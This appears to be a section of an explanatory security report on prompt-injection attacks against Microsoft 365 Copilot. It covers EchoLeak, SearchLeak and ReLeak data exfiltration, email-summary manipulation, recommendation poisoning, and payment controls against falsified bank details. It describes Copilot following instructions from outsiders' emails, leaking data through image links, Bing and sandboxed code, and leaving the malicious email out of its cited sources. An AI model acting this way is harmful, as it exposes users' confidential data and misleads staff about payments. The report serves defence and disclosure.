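Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the bank-details attack on a later version of Copilot. The best evidence on whether it would still work comes from security companies' disclosures of related attacks, experiments with email summaries, and real businesses' attempts to influence AI assistants.

### EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak

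Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, disclosed EchoLeak in June 2025. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack in which an outsider emails an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email and follows the instructions in it. It puts confidential information into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser sends that information to the attacker when it tries to load the image.

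This was a zero-click attack, meaning the victim did not have to open a message or follow a link. The attacker could steal any text that Copilot gave to its model, including the conversation so far and any files or messages Copilot had retrieved. As far as Aim Labs knew, no setting or change in user behaviour could have prevented the theft. Microsoft fixed the flaw and confirmed that it had affected no customers. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability-tracking service, gives the flaw two severity scores, 9.3 and 7.5 out of 10.

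Ravia calls EchoLeak the first known zero-click AI vulnerability. Ten months earlier, Sharbat's email had also changed Copilot's answer without a click, but the attack needed an employee to ask a particular question and then make a payment. EchoLeak has a better claim to be first if the term covers only attacks that do harm without such actions by a user.

To rely less on guessing the employee's question, Aim Labs also wrote one long email with sections on many workplace subjects, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. This is more useful for data theft than for payment fraud. An instruction to steal data can work whatever the employee has asked, but a false account number for a supplier matters only in an answer about that supplier.

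On 15 June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack that required one click. The attacker sent a link that led to a genuine Microsoft address and contained instructions for Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Copilot found an email and sent its subject line, which contained a security code, to the attacker's server. The attack could also have reached calendar entries and company files.

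Microsoft had already fixed this flaw when it published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) on 4 June. The company rated the flaw critical and recorded no exploitation. The numerical score was only 6.5, which The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes to the click the attack required.

The EchoLeak team joined Cato Networks when that company bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed the team's three new zero-click attacks on Copilot. Each began with an email that Copilot retrieved in response to an ordinary question, as in EchoLeak. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes a different exit for the data in each attack:

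- Copilot put the data into an image address, and Microsoft's search engine Bing passed them on to the attacker.
- Copilot saved a document with the data inside a link, and Microsoft's own background processing later followed the link.
- Copilot ran program code that sent the data directly to the attacker. The code ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no network access.

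Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code flaw on 17 September, the document flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November, at least 87 days after Cato reported it. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Cato knows of no real attacks that used these methods.

All of these companies, like Zenity, sell security products, and Ravia's article ends with an advertisement for Aim's protection. But Microsoft fixed each flaw, which is good evidence that the flaws were real.

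### Leaking data and falsifying answers

To steal data through Copilot, an attacker has to influence the model and then get the data out. Microsoft can prevent the theft by blocking the ways data can leave, even if the model still follows the attacker's instructions.

The bank-details attack does harm through the false answer itself, so it does not need a way to send data out. The fixes for EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak therefore do not show that Microsoft has solved the problem of false answers.

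The severity ratings reflect this difference. The scoring system rates confidentiality (whether an attacker can read data) separately from integrity (whether an attacker can alter data). Microsoft rated SearchLeak's effect on confidentiality as high and on integrity as none. Intruder lists the same two ratings for EchoLeak. Giving an employee the wrong account number is mainly an integrity problem.

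Microsoft has also fixed a flaw, CVE-2026-42895, that it calls "Microsoft Copilot Tampering Vulnerability". That could describe a falsified answer, but it could also describe many other faults, so the name alone is no reason to think that Microsoft has fixed the bank-details attack.

Even against data theft, blocking one method may not be enough. SearchLeak used Bing to send data out, and Microsoft had fixed it by 4 June 2026. Less than three months later, Cato reported another attack that used Bing. Varonis first put instructions inside links in Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that Microsoft patched in January 2026. Varonis was surprised that such links also worked in the workplace version.

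EchoLeak and ReLeak support one part of the case against Copilot, that an outsider can give it instructions by email. Both began as Sharbat's attack did, with a stranger's email that Copilot retrieved and whose instructions it followed. ReLeak showed that this was still possible in the summer of 2026, two years after the Black Hat talk. Faisal reports that Microsoft's filters for indirect prompt injection stopped none of the three ReLeak attacks, and quotes the researchers' conclusion that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

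Aim Labs also made Copilot leave the malicious email out of its list of sources. This would help a fraudster, because an employee might become suspicious if Copilot cited a stranger's email for a supplier's bank details. But these attacks did not test whether Copilot would give a false account number instead of the real one when the company's own file contained the real one.

Ravia proposes a defence based on what he calls an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. In EchoLeak, an outside email told the model to search other material for secrets. A filter could look for outside messages that refer to internal data in this way, but it might miss Sharbat's payload, which told the model to use the email and ignore everything else.

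Limiting the content Copilot can index is a sensible protection against leaks, but it could help a fraudster. The Next Web recommends this limit so that a future flaw would expose less. In Zenity's failed Gamma Inc. experiment, Copilot answered from a genuine Excel file instead of using the planted bank details. If a company hid its supplier files from Copilot but still let it search external email, the attacker's bank details might be the only ones Copilot found.

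### Experiments with email summaries

Permiso, another security company, ran the closest published test on Copilot. Its researchers added text to an email and had Copilot summarise the message. Some summaries included a believable security alert that the attacker had written.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) links this research to CVE-2026-26133, which has a severity score of 7.1. The rating includes a high effect on confidentiality and a low effect on integrity, so it gives some weight to the altered summary.

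The result shows that Copilot could still present a stranger's text as part of its own answer in early 2026. It is weaker evidence about bank details, because the employee had asked for a summary of the attacker's email, and Copilot did not have to choose between that email and a conflicting company file. The false alert was also a phishing attempt, so it worked only if the employee responded to an unexpected warning, whereas an employee who asks for a supplier's account number expects to see one.

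*Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) quotes the Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti, who found it most interesting "how much more convincing the output became" inside Copilot. This is plausible, since employees have learned to distrust strange emails but may not distrust their own assistant. But it is a researcher's impression. Measuring the effect would require showing the same alert to one group of employees in an email and to another in a Copilot summary, then comparing how many acted on it.

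Forcepoint, also a security company, tested a simple email summariser instead of Copilot. An Outlook add-in sent each message, including text hidden from the recipient, to a language model. The model's only standing instructions were that it was an email summariser and should summarise the email. According to ThreatCluster's *AI Email Summarizers Vulnerable to Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks*, the hidden text changed the summary in every test. Some summaries gave inflated invoice amounts, and others gave incorrect dates.

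The invoice amounts make this experiment especially relevant to payment fraud. Its perfect success rate does not apply to Copilot, because Forcepoint's summariser had none of the usual safeguards, whereas Zenity had found ten security mechanisms in Copilot in 2024. Steve Wilson, who founded an AI security project at the software-security organisation OWASP, told ReversingLabs that the test was "a good educational demonstration" and that the underlying problem was almost as old as the field of language-model application security.

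In Forcepoint's test, too, the attacker wrote the email that the model summarised. Someone who sends a false invoice can put the wrong amount in the visible text, so hidden instructions add little unless the attacker wants the summary to differ from the message. Sharbat's email did more damage to the answer because it replaced a correct fact from another source. Neither Permiso's test nor Forcepoint's shows how often an attacker could make Copilot do this today.

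### What real attackers have tried

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to influence AI assistants through buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) explains that clicking such a button sent the assistant hidden instructions, for example to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it. The instructions were meant to enter the memory that some assistants keep between conversations. Microsoft calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning" and has added defences to Copilot.

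This is evidence that people outside security research want to change what assistants tell their users. These companies wanted favourable answers, an aim closer to that of the bank-details attack than to that of EchoLeak. The effect may also last longer than that of a poisoned email, because a false memory can influence answers on many subjects, whereas Copilot has to retrieve the email each time.

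However, the method required a click, and promoting a company is far less serious than stealing a payment. Microsoft's report shows that companies tried the method, but it is weaker evidence that users received biased recommendations as a result. It does not show that criminals have used the same method to change bank details.

None of these disclosures, experiments or observations includes a confirmed case of prompt injection diverting a payment. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it would be for data theft. Security teams can look for the traffic a leak produces, and Varonis recommends checking for suspicious Copilot search links, but a false account number in an answer produces no unusual traffic. After a payment went missing, investigators would probably look first for a forged invoice or a hacked mailbox, and might never check what Copilot had told the employee.

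Barracuda's August 2026 simulation of a redirected $247,500 transfer was a controlled test in which the attacker started with a compromised account, so it does not fill this gap.

### Payment controls that do not depend on the model

A company can reduce the risk of fraud by making sure that a wrong answer from Copilot cannot determine where a payment goes, even if it doesn't know whether Copilot is still vulnerable.

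A rule that staff must phone a supplier about any requested change of account does not cover the bank-details attack, because nobody requests a change. The company should also call whenever the account number on a payment differs from the one last used. Staff should take the supplier's phone number from an existing record, since an attacker who can plant a false account number in Copilot's answer may be able to plant a false phone number too.

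Some banks compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account before sending money. If an employee entered "TechCorp Solutions" with the number of an account in the attacker's name, this check could reveal the mismatch. It is less useful if the attacker has opened an account under a similar name, and it works only where the banks support it.

A second employee's approval can help, as long as that employee does not also ask Copilot for the account number. The attacker can send the same email to several people in the finance department, so two matching answers from Copilot could come from the same false source.

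The most direct protection is to take payment data only from a controlled supplier record. The employee selects the supplier in the payment system, which fills in an account number that only a few authorised people can change. Copilot might still give the wrong number, but the employee would have no reason to type it in. The main remaining danger is that someone will copy Copilot's answer into the supplier record, so the company should require a phone call before anyone adds or changes an account there, including for a new supplier.
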